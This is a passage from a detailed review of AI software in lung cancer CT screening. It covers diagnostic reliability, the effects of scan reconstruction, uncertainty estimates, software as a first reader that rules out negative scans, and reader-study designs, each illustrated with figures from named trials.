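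LUNA25 provides stronger evidence than most studies about how algorithms perform on new populations. The algorithms were trained on American data and tested on scans from the three European trials. Teams competing for prizes could add training data only from public sources. But the test scans date from 2004 to 2018, so a programme starting today would screen yet another population.

According to the protocol, the study does not address how software would fit into radiologists' work or how they would respond to its scores. Radboudumc says such systems need prospective studies before clinics use them routinely. Like any enriched test, LUNA25 also can't show how many people a programme would recall.

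## Where readers and algorithms disagree and fail

In LUNA25, the best algorithm ranked more pairs of nodules correctly than the average radiologist did. The two AUCs don't show whether the algorithm and the radiologists got the same nodules wrong, or whether either would give the same answers again. Those are questions of diagnostic reliability, which has four parts:

- **Agreement.** Different readers give the same scan the same result.
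- **Repeatability.** One reader gives the same scan the same result on another day.
- **Stability.** The result survives a change that has nothing to do with disease, such as a repeat scan or another reconstruction.
- **Recognising doubt.** The reader is less confident about the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

A reader can be reliable without being accurate. A reader who calls every scan negative is perfectly consistent but misses every cancer. Two readers with the same AUC can disagree about many nodules, so the spread of AUCs among the eleven readers in van Riel and colleagues' 2017 study doesn't show how often they disagreed. But poor reliability limits accuracy, because when two radiologists put the same scan in different categories, at most one is right.

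### Cohen's kappa

The share of scans on which two readers agree can be misleading. Most screening scans are negative, so two readers would often agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans:

| | B positive | B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A negative | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 scans. If each had handed out 20 positive calls at random, they would both have called about 4 scans positive (20% of 20%) and 64 negative (80% of 80%), and so agreed on 68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

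kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When there are several categories, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common positive calls are. If each radiologist had called 50 scans positive and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. A kappa from an enriched test set therefore can't be compared directly with one from a screening programme. In the Brazilian trial by dos Santos and colleagues, where positive calls were the minority, the software and radiologists agreed on 81% of scans, but kappa was only 0.54.

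### How much radiologists differ on screening scans

In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs* (2018), van Riel, Jacobs and colleagues asked three radiologists and four residents to categorise 160 NLST scans. A quarter of the scans were in category 1 or 2, and a quarter each were in categories 3, 4A and 4B. For half of the scans, the readers also had the previous year's scan. The weighted kappa between pairs of readers averaged 0.67.

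Comparing every reader with every other on every scan gives 3,360 pairs of readings. The two readers chose different categories in 29% of pairs, and in 8% the difference would have changed the time to the next examination by nine months or more. Disagreements would probably be less common in a screening programme, because most of its scans are clearly negative.

In 74% of the disagreements, the two readers had based the category on different nodules. When they had picked the same nodule, they mostly differed on its size, which led to a large difference in follow-up only once. Thirteen people were diagnosed with cancer within the year, and the seven readers put their scans in category 4A or 4B in 87 of 91 readings. The other four readings were all of one scan, where those readers had chosen a harmless nodule instead of the cancer.

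The readers also made clerical errors in 6% of readings, assigning a category that didn't fit their own measurements. The researchers corrected these errors before calculating kappa. A program that applies the Lung-RADS table to its own measurements wouldn't make this mistake.

Agreement can be much worse between hospitals. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 people whom 29 Korean hospitals had referred to a larger centre after screening. Kappa between the original reports and the centre's was 0.30. The centre moved 19 people from category 4 to category 1 or 2, and none of them was diagnosed with lung cancer during the available follow-up. It also recognised two cancers that the referring hospitals had taken for infections.

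The agreement score of 0.30 probably exaggerates how much radiologists usually disagree. Most people come to such a centre because a first radiologist found something suspicious, so the sample contains many of the first hospitals' false alarms and few scans on which everyone agrees. The centre's reports agreed far better with a blinded thoracic radiologist (0.82), but this radiologist was one of the three who had written those reports, so the score may partly reflect agreement with their own readings from more than six months earlier.

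Even that sort of agreement isn't perfect, as Soh and colleagues found when mammogram readers read the same set twice.

### The same patient in a different reconstruction

Software normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same file, so a harder test is whether its answer holds when a patient's file changes. Researchers can do this without rescanning anyone by reconstructing the same raw data in several ways.

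In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial program on four versions of each screening scan from 300 people in Tianjin, China. They checked whether it reported a solid or part-solid nodule of at least 30 cubic mm. Two radiologists, working by consensus, had found such a nodule in 111 of the 300 people. The research team included staff of Coreline Soft, which makes the program.

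| Version of the scan | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa with the radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft kernel, 1 mm slices | 77.5% | 87.3% | 0.65 |
| Medium-soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 74.8% | 85.2% | 0.60 |
| Soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 74.8% | 85.7% | 0.60 |
| Sharp kernel, 1 mm slices | 31.5% | 91.0% | 0.25 |

Slice thickness made little difference, but the sharp kernel cut sensitivity by more than half. The program still marked 82% of the radiologists' nodules on the sharp images, compared with 87% on the medium-soft images. But it classified many solid nodules as calcified and left them out of the result, since calcified nodules are nearly always benign. This accounts for 58 of its 76 misses. A hospital that sent the wrong image series to this program would get plausible reports with no warning of the problem.

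The effect on size is smaller. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) compares soft and sharp versions of the same NLST scans. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, enough to move 8 of 155 nodules across a 6 or 8 mm limit. In a larger sample, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit and none above 10 mm did. The software's confidence that a nodule was there didn't change significantly. In both studies, detection was fairly stable, but the later steps that determine follow-up were not.

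Risk scores can also shift, sometimes without visibly changing the group totals. *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation* describes a test on 196 malignant nodules, with noise added to the scans to imitate lower radiation doses. At a quarter of the original dose, 13 nodules moved to another risk group, eight of them to a lower one, but the number of cancers in the lowest group only changed from eight to seven. At a twentieth of the original dose, 29 nodules moved, 22 of them to a lower group.

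Changes in how a scan is reconstructed can alter Sybil's risk scores, and move people across a recall threshold, without changing its AUC. Two tests of Sybil that seem to contradict each other can therefore both be right. In *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, Simon, Mikhael and colleagues compared pairs of NLST reconstructions. They found a one-year AUC of 0.98 with both a standard and a lung filter, and about the same with 2 mm and 5 mm slices. The only significant difference was between the best and worst combinations of settings, for cancers two to four years ahead. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024), which tested six versions of 169 scans, reports that Sybil's risk scores varied with kernel and slice thickness.

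A new reconstruction is a mild test because the person hasn't moved or taken another breath. A second scan after a short interval, which some NELSON participants had, is a stricter test. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* reports that software measured the aorta, coronary calcium and emphysema consistently on the two scans, but these are not nodules. A comparable test for nodules used chest X-rays. In that study, summarised by ESR, a detection program set to a high-specificity threshold gave different results for the two X-rays in 15 of 169 pairs taken a short time apart. Its output varied less for nodules that were easy to see or had a large solid part.

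### Cancers on scans that radiologists had called negative

In *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020) re-examined the earlier scans of 113 people in the NLST who had a negative scan and then a cancer at the next round. Two radiologists looked for a nodule where the cancer later appeared, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then ran a detection program trained on LIDC-IDRI and made by Monitor Corporation, where one of the researchers worked.

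| Rule for a positive nodule | Cancers visible on the earlier scan | Marked by the software |
|---|---|---|
| NLST, 4 mm or more | 74 of 113 (65%) | 70 of 74 (95%) |
| Lung-RADS category 3 or higher | 60 of 113 (53%) | 59 of 60 (98%) |

The radiologists who reviewed the scans knew that cancer had followed, which makes a faint spot much easier to find and to take seriously. The software marked nearly all of the same spots without that knowledge, so hindsight alone can't explain the reviewers' findings. It's less clear why the trial's radiologists had called the scans negative. Cho and colleagues think they overlooked the nodules, since these cancers resembled the trial's other cancers in stage and cell type. But stage and cell type at diagnosis are weak evidence of how a nodule looked a year earlier. Some radiologists may have seen the nodule and taken it for a scar, in which case a mark from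 the software might not have changed their minds.

To measure how often the program raises false alarms, Cho and colleagues ran it on 263 negative scans from people with no lung cancer diagnosis during the trial. It flagged 59 of them (22%). The radiologists agreed that 32 of these showed a nodule in category 3 or higher, so Cho and colleagues count only the other 27 (10%) as false alarms, with 0.16 false marks per scan. That is a fair way to score detection, but in a screening programme all 59 are people without cancer who would need another scan.

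These figures give an estimate of how many extra positive scans would accompany each additional cancer found. Cho and colleagues compared 135 cancers of this kind with 36,929 negative scans. If the software flagged 22% of those scans, it would add about 8,300 positive results and, at the rate in the table, mark about 70 of the cancers. That is one cancer for roughly 120 extra positive scans, compared with one in 27 among the scans that radiologists called positive in the trial's first round. Finding those 70 cancers a year earlier could still be worthwhile, but the yield is much lower than a reader might expect from the 98%.

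### Cancers that the software missed

Cho and colleagues' test includes only cancers that radiologists had not acted on, so it can't show how many cancers the software would miss among those radiologists caught. Fukumoto, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) tested this with a different program in *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*. They selected 43 of the 10,217 people screened at a Japanese hospital, all with cancers that radiologists had suspected and pathologists then confirmed.

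The program, made by Fujifilm, marked 40 of the 43 cancers (93%). With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 81% to 99%. One of the three it missed was a small nodule beside the large vessels at the root of the lung. The other two were in atypical cysts, which are air-filled spaces with a thick or uneven wall or an attached nodule. A program trained on compact solid nodules may not detect a tumour growing along the wall of a cyst. Fukumoto and colleagues attribute such misses to too few training examples.

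The program also made 300 false marks, or 7.0 per scan. Most were on harmless structures next to the fissures between the lobes, and most of the rest were next to blood vessels. The program in Cho and colleagues' study made 0.16 false marks per scan, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Cho and colleagues counted only marks in Lung-RADS category 3 or higher, which for a solid nodule on a first scan means at least 6 mm. Fukumoto and colleagues counted every mark, and their program detects solid nodules as small as 3 mm. They also gave it slices 1 or 2 mm thick, although the manufacturer recommends 5 mm.

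### Knowing when an answer is doubtful

Errors do less harm if the software can identify the cases in which it is likely to be wrong, because a radiologist can then take over. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, added such a warning to the network that had done about as well as radiologists on Danish nodules. The network is really a group of 20, each of which gives a nodule its own probability of cancer, p. For each of the 20, they calculated the entropy:

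H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The uncertainty score is the average of the 20 entropies. Peeters and colleagues set the threshold at 0.51, so that the most uncertain tenth of the 883 Danish nodules counted as doubtful. They then applied the same threshold to 374 nodules from patients at a Dutch hospital.

| | AUC, all nodules | AUC, sure | AUC, doubtful | Share doubtful |
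|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trial | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 10% |
| Dutch hospital | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 27% |

The warning picks out nodules that the network ranks badly, and it appeared more often on the hospital scans, which differed more from the training data. Part of the drop to 0.62 results from the method itself, because nodules that all 20 networks score near 0 or 1 are the easiest to rank and can't be in the doubtful group. Removing the doubtful nodules didn't raise the AUC for the rest of the Danish set, although sensitivity at 95% specificity rose from 68% to just over 80%.

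The doubtful nodules included 25 of the 65 Danish cancers but only 64 of the 818 benign nodules. The doubtful benign nodules averaged 12.3 mm, twice the average for the other benign nodules, and 44% of them were part-solid or hazy, compared with 13% of the others. Only 2% of small solid nodules were doubtful. A programme that sent the doubtful nodules to a radiologist would therefore send about a tenth of all nodules and more than a third of the cancers.

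The score has a weakness that follows from the formula. It measures how close each network is to 0.5, not how much the networks disagree:

| Scores from the 20 networks | Average risk | Uncertainty score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | Sure |
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Doubtful |
| Ten at 0.01, ten at 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.08 | Sure |

In the last row, the networks' predictions are complete opposites, yet the nodule is still classed as certain. Such an extreme split is unlikely among networks trained on the same data, but milder ones could go undetected. Calculating the entropy of the average risk instead would give 1.00 in that row.

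A low uncertainty score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. At 95% specificity, the network missed about seven of the 40 Danish cancers to which it had given low uncertainty scores.

### Whether humans and software miss the same cancers

Suppose a radiologist and a software program each find 80 of 100 cancers, and a screening service recalls anyone flagged by either. If they miss the same 20, the software finds no additional cancers. If their misses are unrelated, only about four cancers escape both, and together they find about 96. Two equally accurate programs can therefore differ greatly in how much they help a radiologist. False alarms also depend on overlap, so if each reader flags 10% of the people without cancer, together they flag between 10% and 20%.

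The evidence on detection suggests that the cancers radiologists miss overlap only partly with those the software misses. Cho and colleagues' program marked most of the visible cancers that the trial's radiologists had passed over, and Fukumoto and colleagues' program missed a few that radiologists had suspected. Neither study could count the cancers that both would miss, because each started from cases that either the radiologists or the software had already got right or wrong. In the Brazilian trial, the software and the radiologists both flagged all nine cancers, so there were no misses to compare.

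Radiologists and software probably share a weakness with cysts. Fukumoto and colleagues cite an analysis of NELSON in which 22% of the cancers that radiologists missed at the first screening were associated with cystic spaces. If software is also poor at recognising cysts, both will tend to miss the same cancers, and the remedy is to train the software on more examples of them.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, describes a study of chest X-rays in which the software missed 68 nodules that radiologists found, radiologists missed 91 that the software found, and both missed nodules in 89 patients. Radiologists and the software could have helped each other considerably. Ribs and the heart can hide nodules on an X-ray, so there may be fewer shared misses on CT.

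The closest evidence on judging nodules already found compares software with rules. Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025), in *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, tested a commercial network on 105 malignant and 317 benign nodules at a German hospital. The network rated three of the cancers as low risk, while the PanCan formula and Lung-RADS each rated nine as low risk. Part of this advantage comes from the thresholds, since the network also raised more false alarms (142, compared with 113 for PanCan and 115 for Lung-RADS). Its sensitivity was similar in patients with emphysema. It caught every cancer in patients with scarring lung disease, but there were only eight.

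The overlap between radiologists' and algorithms' errors also determines whether it helps to send doubtful nodules to a radiologist. Large benign nodules and part-solid ones can be hard for people too, and Peeters and colleagues didn't test radiologists on the doubtful group. If radiologists also had an AUC near 0.62 on those nodules, referring them would take up radiologists' time and prevent few errors.

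## Software as first reader, ruling out negative scans

Most screening scans show nothing that calls for action, yet a radiologist has to look at every one. With software as the first reader, radiologists would read only the scans it doesn't rule out. The software rules out a scan, and the person gets a negative result, if it finds no nodule or only nodules below a set volume. The main European studies of this idea use a limit of 100 cubic mm.

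The fifth premise, that accuracy in a test predicts what happens in a programme, matters a great deal here because nobody corrects the software when it wrongly clears a scan. A radiologist spends a few minutes clearing a harmless scan that the software flags, but a cancer that the software misses keeps growing until the next screening round, a year or two later, or until it causes symptoms. AUC is a poor measure of this risk because it covers every possible threshold, while a first reader works at one. The relevant measure is how many cancers, and how many people who needed a referral, are among the scans that the software removes.

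### Why negative predictive value is nearly always high

Studies of first readers usually report the negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are right. If p is the share of people with cancer, it is

negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − p)) / (specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p).

When p is small, the last term is tiny whatever the sensitivity. Take 10,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, and three programs that each flag a quarter of the people without cancer:

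| Program | Scans removed | Cancers among them | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90 of the 100 cancers | 7,435 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Flags 50 of the 100 cancers | 7,475 | 50 | 99.3% |
| Picks scans at random | 7,500 | 75 | 99.0% |

The useless program scores 99.0%, less than one percentage point below the good one.

*Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (2026) used 4,104 first-round scans from BioMILD, an Italian screening trial, and counted every lung cancer diagnosed within two years. The software and the original human readings both had a negative predictive value of 99.8%. Ruling out as many scans at random as the software did would have given 98.3%, so the number of cancers ruled out is far more informative than these percentages. Random selection would have ruled out about 51 of the 68 cancers, while the software ruled out six and the human readers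 seven.

### A prototype in Moscow

*Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI* (Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) was an early test that compared prototype software with five experienced radiologists on scans from 283 people in Moscow's screening programme. A panel decided whether each person's largest solid nodule reached 100 cubic mm. Everyone had at least one solid nodule and nobody developed lung cancer within two years, so the study could test how well the readers sorted nodules by volume but not whether they missed cancers.

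| Reader | Called too small, though the panel disagreed | Called large enough, though the panel disagreed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 53 | 61 |
| Radiologist 1 | 21 | 22 | 43 |
| Radiologist 2 | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Radiologist 3 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Radiologist 4 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Radiologist 5 | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The software made fewer negative misclassifications than four of the five radiologists, but it made the most errors overall. Radiologist 3 did better than the software on both counts. Lancaster and colleagues suspect that the software often counted part of an adjoining blood vessel or the lung's lining as part of the nodule. A reader who overestimates volumes will rarely call a large nodule small, so a low number of negative misclassifications doesn't by itself show better reading.

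Lancaster and colleagues estimated that using software as a first reader could cut radiologists' workload by 77.4% to 86.7%. The software cleared 155 (55%) of the 283 real scans. For both figures, they added 283 imaginary people without nodules, because about half of NELSON's participants had none, and assumed that the software would clear them all. The upper figure also leaves out the 53 false alarms that the software raised on the real scans. Lancaster and colleagues called for a test on unselected screening scans.

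### Missed nodules and missed referrals in 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN

*Feasibility of AI as first reader* tested a later version of the software, AVIEW-LCS from the South Korean company Coreline Soft, on 3,678 first-round scans. Radiologists read the same scans independently, and an expert panel provided the reference standard.

| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Negative misclassifications | 31 (0.8%) | 407 (11.1%) |
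| Nodule above 300 cubic mm | 3 | 4 |
| Nodule of 100 to 300 cubic mm | 28 | 403 |
| Missed referrals, out of 102 | 3 (2.9%) | 12 (11.8%) |

The difference between the software's 31 misclassifications and the radiologists' 407 is far too large to be chance. But nearly all of it comes from mid-sized nodules, which lead to a repeat scan after three months rather than immediate referral. Among the nodules large enough for immediate referral, the software missed three and the radiologists missed four. The radiologists also missed eight referrals for people whose nodules only qualified after the three-month scan. Their other 395 misclassifications did not involve a missed referral.

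A simple test comparing the 3 and 12 missed referrals gives a P value of about .04, so the software probably does miss fewer, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Many people whom a programme refers also turn out to be healthy, so a missed referral isn't always a missed cancer.

The two counts of negative misclassifications, 31 for the software and 407 for the radiologists, add up to exactly the study's total of 438, so no scan appears in both. Either the software and the radiologists never missed a nodule in the same scan or, as seems more likely, the panel checked only scans on which they disagreed. If, for instance, 1,000 of the scans had a nodule above the limit and the two sides' misses were unrelated, both would have missed nodules in about 23 of the same scans. Adding 23 to each count would barely change the comparison, but it would raise the software's total from 31 to 54,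 and that total matters more for a first reader.

The journal has since published a corrigendum, listed by the University of Groningen, which is worth checking before relying on the paper's exact counts.

### One UKLS cancer below the limit

In *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Coreline's software on 1,252 first-round UKLS scans. They calculated its negative predictive value once against an expert panel and once against cancers that pathologists had confirmed.

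| Reference standard | Scans that should be positive | Software's negative predictive value | Value if scans were removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel found a nodule of at least 100 cubic mm | 437 (35%) | 92.0% | 65% |
| Lung cancer | 31 (2.5%) | 99.8% | 97.5% |

Both rows use the same software results. The second value is higher mainly because far fewer people had cancer than had a nodule above the limit.

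The software cleared about two thirds of the scans, with a negative predictive value of 92.0%. Roughly 66 of the cleared scans had a nodule that, according to the panel, needed at least an early repeat scan. That is about 15% of the 437 scans the panel classed as positive or indeterminate. The human readers misclassified more scans than the software did, but 15% is still a substantial share to rule out without anyone reading the scans.

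The software detected a nodule in all 31 people with cancer, but it measured one person's nodule at under 100 cubic mm and classed the scan as negative. Under the proposed workflow, no radiologist would have opened that scan, and the person would have received a negative result. The software's sensitivity as first reader was therefore 30 out of 31, or 97%, though with so few cancers the true figure could be as low as 83%. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that using the software as first reader "does not lead to missed lung cancers". In *AI successfully reduces workload in lung cancer screening*, the University of Liverpool says that all the confirmed cancers were among the scans the software flagged for review, which contradicts the paper's results.

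One can blame the volume limit rather than the software, because a radiologist who measured the same volume and followed the same rule would also have called the scan negative. In NELSON, people with nodules that small had no significantly higher cancer risk than people with no nodules, so a programme might reasonably accept an occasional delayed diagnosis. But this argument supports only the narrower claim that, in this study, the software missed no cancers that a correct application of the rule would have caught.

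### How much reading the software would save

The same abstract gives an estimated maximum workload cut of 79%. *AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a summary of the paper on HealthManagement.org, adds that the minimum was 67% and that the maximum accounts for additional negative cases from the trial. UKLS had scanned 1,994 people, 742 more than the study included. Clearing all 742 of those and 67% of the 1,252 in the study would have removed 79% of the total. The maximum therefore appears to rest on scans that the software didn't read in this study, similar to the imaginary participants in Moscow.

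The 67% also includes the scan with the missed cancer. A lower limit might have caught that cancer, but it would have sent more scans to radiologists. Other studies used different limits and different software:

| Scans | Number of scans | Removed by the software | Cancers among the removed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKLS | 1,252 | About 67% | 1 of 31 |
| BioMILD | 4,104 | 75% | 6 of 68 |
| Stockholm | 990 | About 52% | None of those already treated |
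| Brazil | 779 | 65% | 0 of 9 |

The Brazilian figures come from dos Santos and colleagues, whose software assigned Lung-RADS categories. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* gives a possible reduction in reading workload of 49%, because it counts only the 489 scans that the software cleared correctly. UKLS and BioMILD counted cancers differently. BioMILD included every cancer diagnosed within two years, and some of those tumours may have been too small to see on the first scan. Its 6 of 68 therefore looks worse beside the UKLS result than it is.

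Clear scans are probably the quickest to read, so removing them reduces reading time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of scans. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, describes a simulation in which radiologists interpreted only the scans that software had flagged. Mean interpretation time fell from 164 to 143 seconds, or 13%. The saving in a programme could differ depending on how many scans are negative. According to *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, a European survey, there is no known study of how software changes workload in actual lung screening.

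### Two readers in a row

The studies compare software alone with radiologists alone, but a first-reader programme uses both. A scan leads to action only if the software flags it and a radiologist then agrees that action is needed. If radiologists read the flagged scans just as they would have without the software, the programme cannot find any cancer they would have missed, but it can miss cancers they would have found on scans the software rules out.

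In BioMILD, the human readers missed seven of the 68 cancers and the software missed six. A programme using the software as first reader would miss between seven cancers, if the readers also missed all six of the software's, and 13, if the two sets did not overlap. In 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, the radiologists missed 12 referrals and the software missed three different ones, so the two combined would miss 15 of 102, compared with 12 for radiologists alone.

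In practice, radiologists would probably see the software's marks and volumes on the scans they received, and might then catch many of the 12. But that benefit would come from assisted reading, which a programme could use without removing any scans from the radiologists' list. The case for removing scans therefore depends on whether the time saved outweighs the additional misses.

Fewer false alarms are the stronger argument for having radiologists read only the scans that software flags. The BioMILD software itself raised more false alarms than the human readings, about 980 compared with 400, and its specificity was 75.7% against their 90.0%. This would be a serious problem if the software worked alone, but when it reads first, its false alarms mainly take up radiologists' time, because they can clear the scans it wrongly flags. Radiologists would also no longer recall people whose scans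 only they would have flagged. In the simulation, specificity rose from 88.8% to 90.3% and the recall rate fell from 22.1% to 20.8%.

### A volume rule and harmless-looking nodules

The reference standard in the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN and UKLS studies is based on a volume limit, which suits a reader that measures the volume of every nodule it finds. Near the limit, a difference of only 0.2 mm in a round nodule's width changes its volume by a tenth, so one reader can easily measure a nodule as above the limit and another measure the same nodule as below it. Lancaster and colleagues show a nodule from Moscow that the software measured at 117 cubic mm, one radiologist at 103, and two others at about 60. Under the panel's verdict, the two lowest readings counted as errors, although both radiologists had seen the nodule.

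A programme that uses a volume rule needs readers who apply it consistently, so it is fair to test whether they do. But applying the rule is a different skill from recognising cancer, and the 407 misclassifications were not necessarily failures to see something dangerous.

Some of the radiologists may also have seen a large enough nodule and dismissed it as benign. Such a nodule would most likely be perifissural. *Evaluation of a novel deep learning–based classifier for perifissural nodules* describes these as smooth, solid, oval or triangular nodules attached to a fissure between the lobes of the lung. They make up about 20 to 30% of solid nodules and are generally thought to be lymph nodes. Some double in volume within 400 days, as cancers can, but all typical ones in earlier studies proved benign. In *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging,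 Revel, Biederer and colleagues (2025) advise radiologists to recognise such benign nodules to avoid unnecessary follow-up. If the panel went by volume alone, it would have recorded negative misclassifications for a radiologist who followed this advice.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow*, analysed UKLS scans with software that can't tell perifissural nodules from others. It flagged 431 of 1,252 people for a nodule with a solid part of at least 100 cubic mm. Three readers, with a senior radiologist as arbiter, classed 57 of the nodules as typical perifissural ones. Of the 1,252 people, 24 (1.9%) were flagged only because of such a nodule. At the same rate, 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN would have about 70 such people among its 3,678. Even if radiologists had dismissed all of these nodules, that would explain only about a sixth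 of their 407 misclassifications. Scars and other benign nodules could account for more, but probably not for most of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues address a different objection, that these harmless nodules would fill the radiologists' list and cancel the saving. They call that concern unfounded, and their data support this, since the 24 people make up less than 6% of those flagged. None of the 57 nodules was malignant, but that result alone is compatible with a cancer risk of up to about 6%, so the evidence that such nodules are harmless comes mostly from the earlier studies.

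### Measuring growth at follow-up

All these results concern first scans. On a repeat scan, the software also has to judge whether a nodule has grown. Researchers usually express growth as the volume doubling time:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(new volume / old volume).

A nodule that grows from 120 to 150 cubic mm in 90 days has a doubling time of 280 days. A shorter doubling time means faster growth and a stronger suspicion of cancer.

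Jiang, Lancaster and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance for nodule volume doubling time in the follow-up*, tested software on 939 repeat scans from 710 UKLS participants. A scan was positive if the largest nodule had a solid part of at least 100 cubic mm and a doubling time of 400 days or less. Among the scans taken after three months, an expert panel found 11 positive. The software missed one of them, and the human readers missed between two and seven. With only 11 cases, the software's true miss rate could be from almost zero to about 40%, so the study is too small to show whether the software differs from the best human reader.

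The software also raised 28 false alarms on the 361 three-month scans (7.8%), nearly three for each of the ten it flagged correctly. On the 578 scans taken after 12 months, it raised only five (0.9%). The time between scans probably explains much of this difference. To reach a doubling time of 400 days, a 6 mm nodule has to widen by about 0.3 mm in three months but 1.4 mm in a year, so a small measuring error is much more likely to look like growth at three months.

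Screening detected lung cancers in nine participants. The panel called four of the cancers positive, and the software found fast growth in all four at the three-month scan, whereas the human readers missed or delayed between one and three. The panel had called the other five negative, mainly because they were below 100 cubic mm, but the software measured a doubling time of 400 days or less in three of them. This suggests that growth could reveal some cancers that the volume limit excludes, although a programme would need to know how many small benign nodules also appear to grow that fast. People whose nodules were below 100 cubic mm at the first scan wouldn't have a three-month scan under a first-reader rule with that limit.

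### Shared software and shared authors

The Moscow, UKLS and 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN studies are not fully independent of one another. All three tested software from Coreline Soft, form part of Harriet Lancaster's doctoral thesis, *Real World Lung Cancer Screening Challenges* (2026), and have Matthijs Oudkerk as an author. In the Moscow paper, Oudkerk declared that he was scientific director and a shareholder of the Institute for Diagnostic Accuracy, a Dutch research institute that took part in the work. Jaeyoun Yi, who declared the same two roles at Coreline Soft, is an author of the Moscow paper and the three UKLS papers. Moscow's health department supported four of the Moscow authors, and the European Union funds the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN trial, according to an ESR abstract.

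Oudkerk told the University of Liverpool that the UKLS study was a milestone because it had confirmed cancers and more than five years of follow-up. Those are strengths, and company ties can't change which people had cancer. Such ties could more easily affect how a paper presents its results, for instance whether it counts as missed a cancer that the software detected but ruled out. The BioMILD study, led by a different group, provides some independent support, since its software was about as sensitive as the human readings.

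Results for one product may not hold for another, or for the same product on different images. *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* ran several programs on scans from HANSE, a German screening trial. The programs detected solid nodules accurately, but they measured volumes so differently that the Lung-RADS category changed in 38% of cases. The Coreline program that Mao and colleagues tested did far worse on scans reconstructed with a sharp kernel. If a hospital used software as the first reader for such scans, nobody would open the ones the software had wrongly cleared.

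A first reader that looks only for nodules can also clear a scan that shows another serious problem. Lancaster and colleagues acknowledge this in the Moscow paper, but argue that in NELSON, findings outside the lungs brought little benefit compared with the main purpose of screening. This answers the objection for most incidental findings, but not for cancers that don't look like nodules. Revel and colleagues warn that current algorithms may miss large lung masses and lesions in the central chest.

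Revel and colleagues also note that European regulators have cleared the available products as aids to radiologists, and that there is limited evidence on how well most of them perform on their own. They suggest using the software as a second reader or alongside the radiologist, who would still look at every scan.

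## Radiologists reading with software, in tests and in practice

Most clinics use lung-nodule software as an aid, and a radiologist still reads every scan and makes the decision, so a programme's results depend on what radiologists do with the software's marks and scores. A test of software alone against radiologists alone can't measure that, even if it satisfies the other four premises.

Software can assist radiologists in two ways. In concurrent reading, its marks are on the screen from the start. In second-read assistance, the radiologist first reads the scan without help, then sees the marks and can change the assessment. The second method takes longer, but with concurrent marks, radiologists may search less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

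*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024), found only one study that tried both methods on screening scans. Sensitivity was 79% with concurrent marks and 80% with second-read assistance, and specificity was 81% and 82%, respectively. With six readers and only 57 screening scans, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

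### The crossover design

To measure how much software helps, researchers usually ask the same radiologists to read the same scans with and without it. Readers who remember a scan have an advantage the second time, so researchers leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two sessions. In the studies Geppert and colleagues reviewed, it usually lasted two to eight weeks, but one study had none.

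A gap doesn't stop readers from getting better with practice. A crossover design deals with this by having readers use the software for half the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. Suppose a reader's AUC without help is 0.80, practice adds 0.02 in the second session, and the software adds another 0.02:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the scans | Without software: 0.80 | With software: 0.84 |
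| Other half | With software: 0.82 | Without software: 0.82 |

The AUC averages 0.83 with software and 0.81 without it, so the study correctly measures a gain of 0.02. If the reader had first read every scan without software, the gain would appear to be 0.04. Several studies in the review used that fixed order.

Neither design removes the laboratory effect.

### Eleven studies up to March 2023

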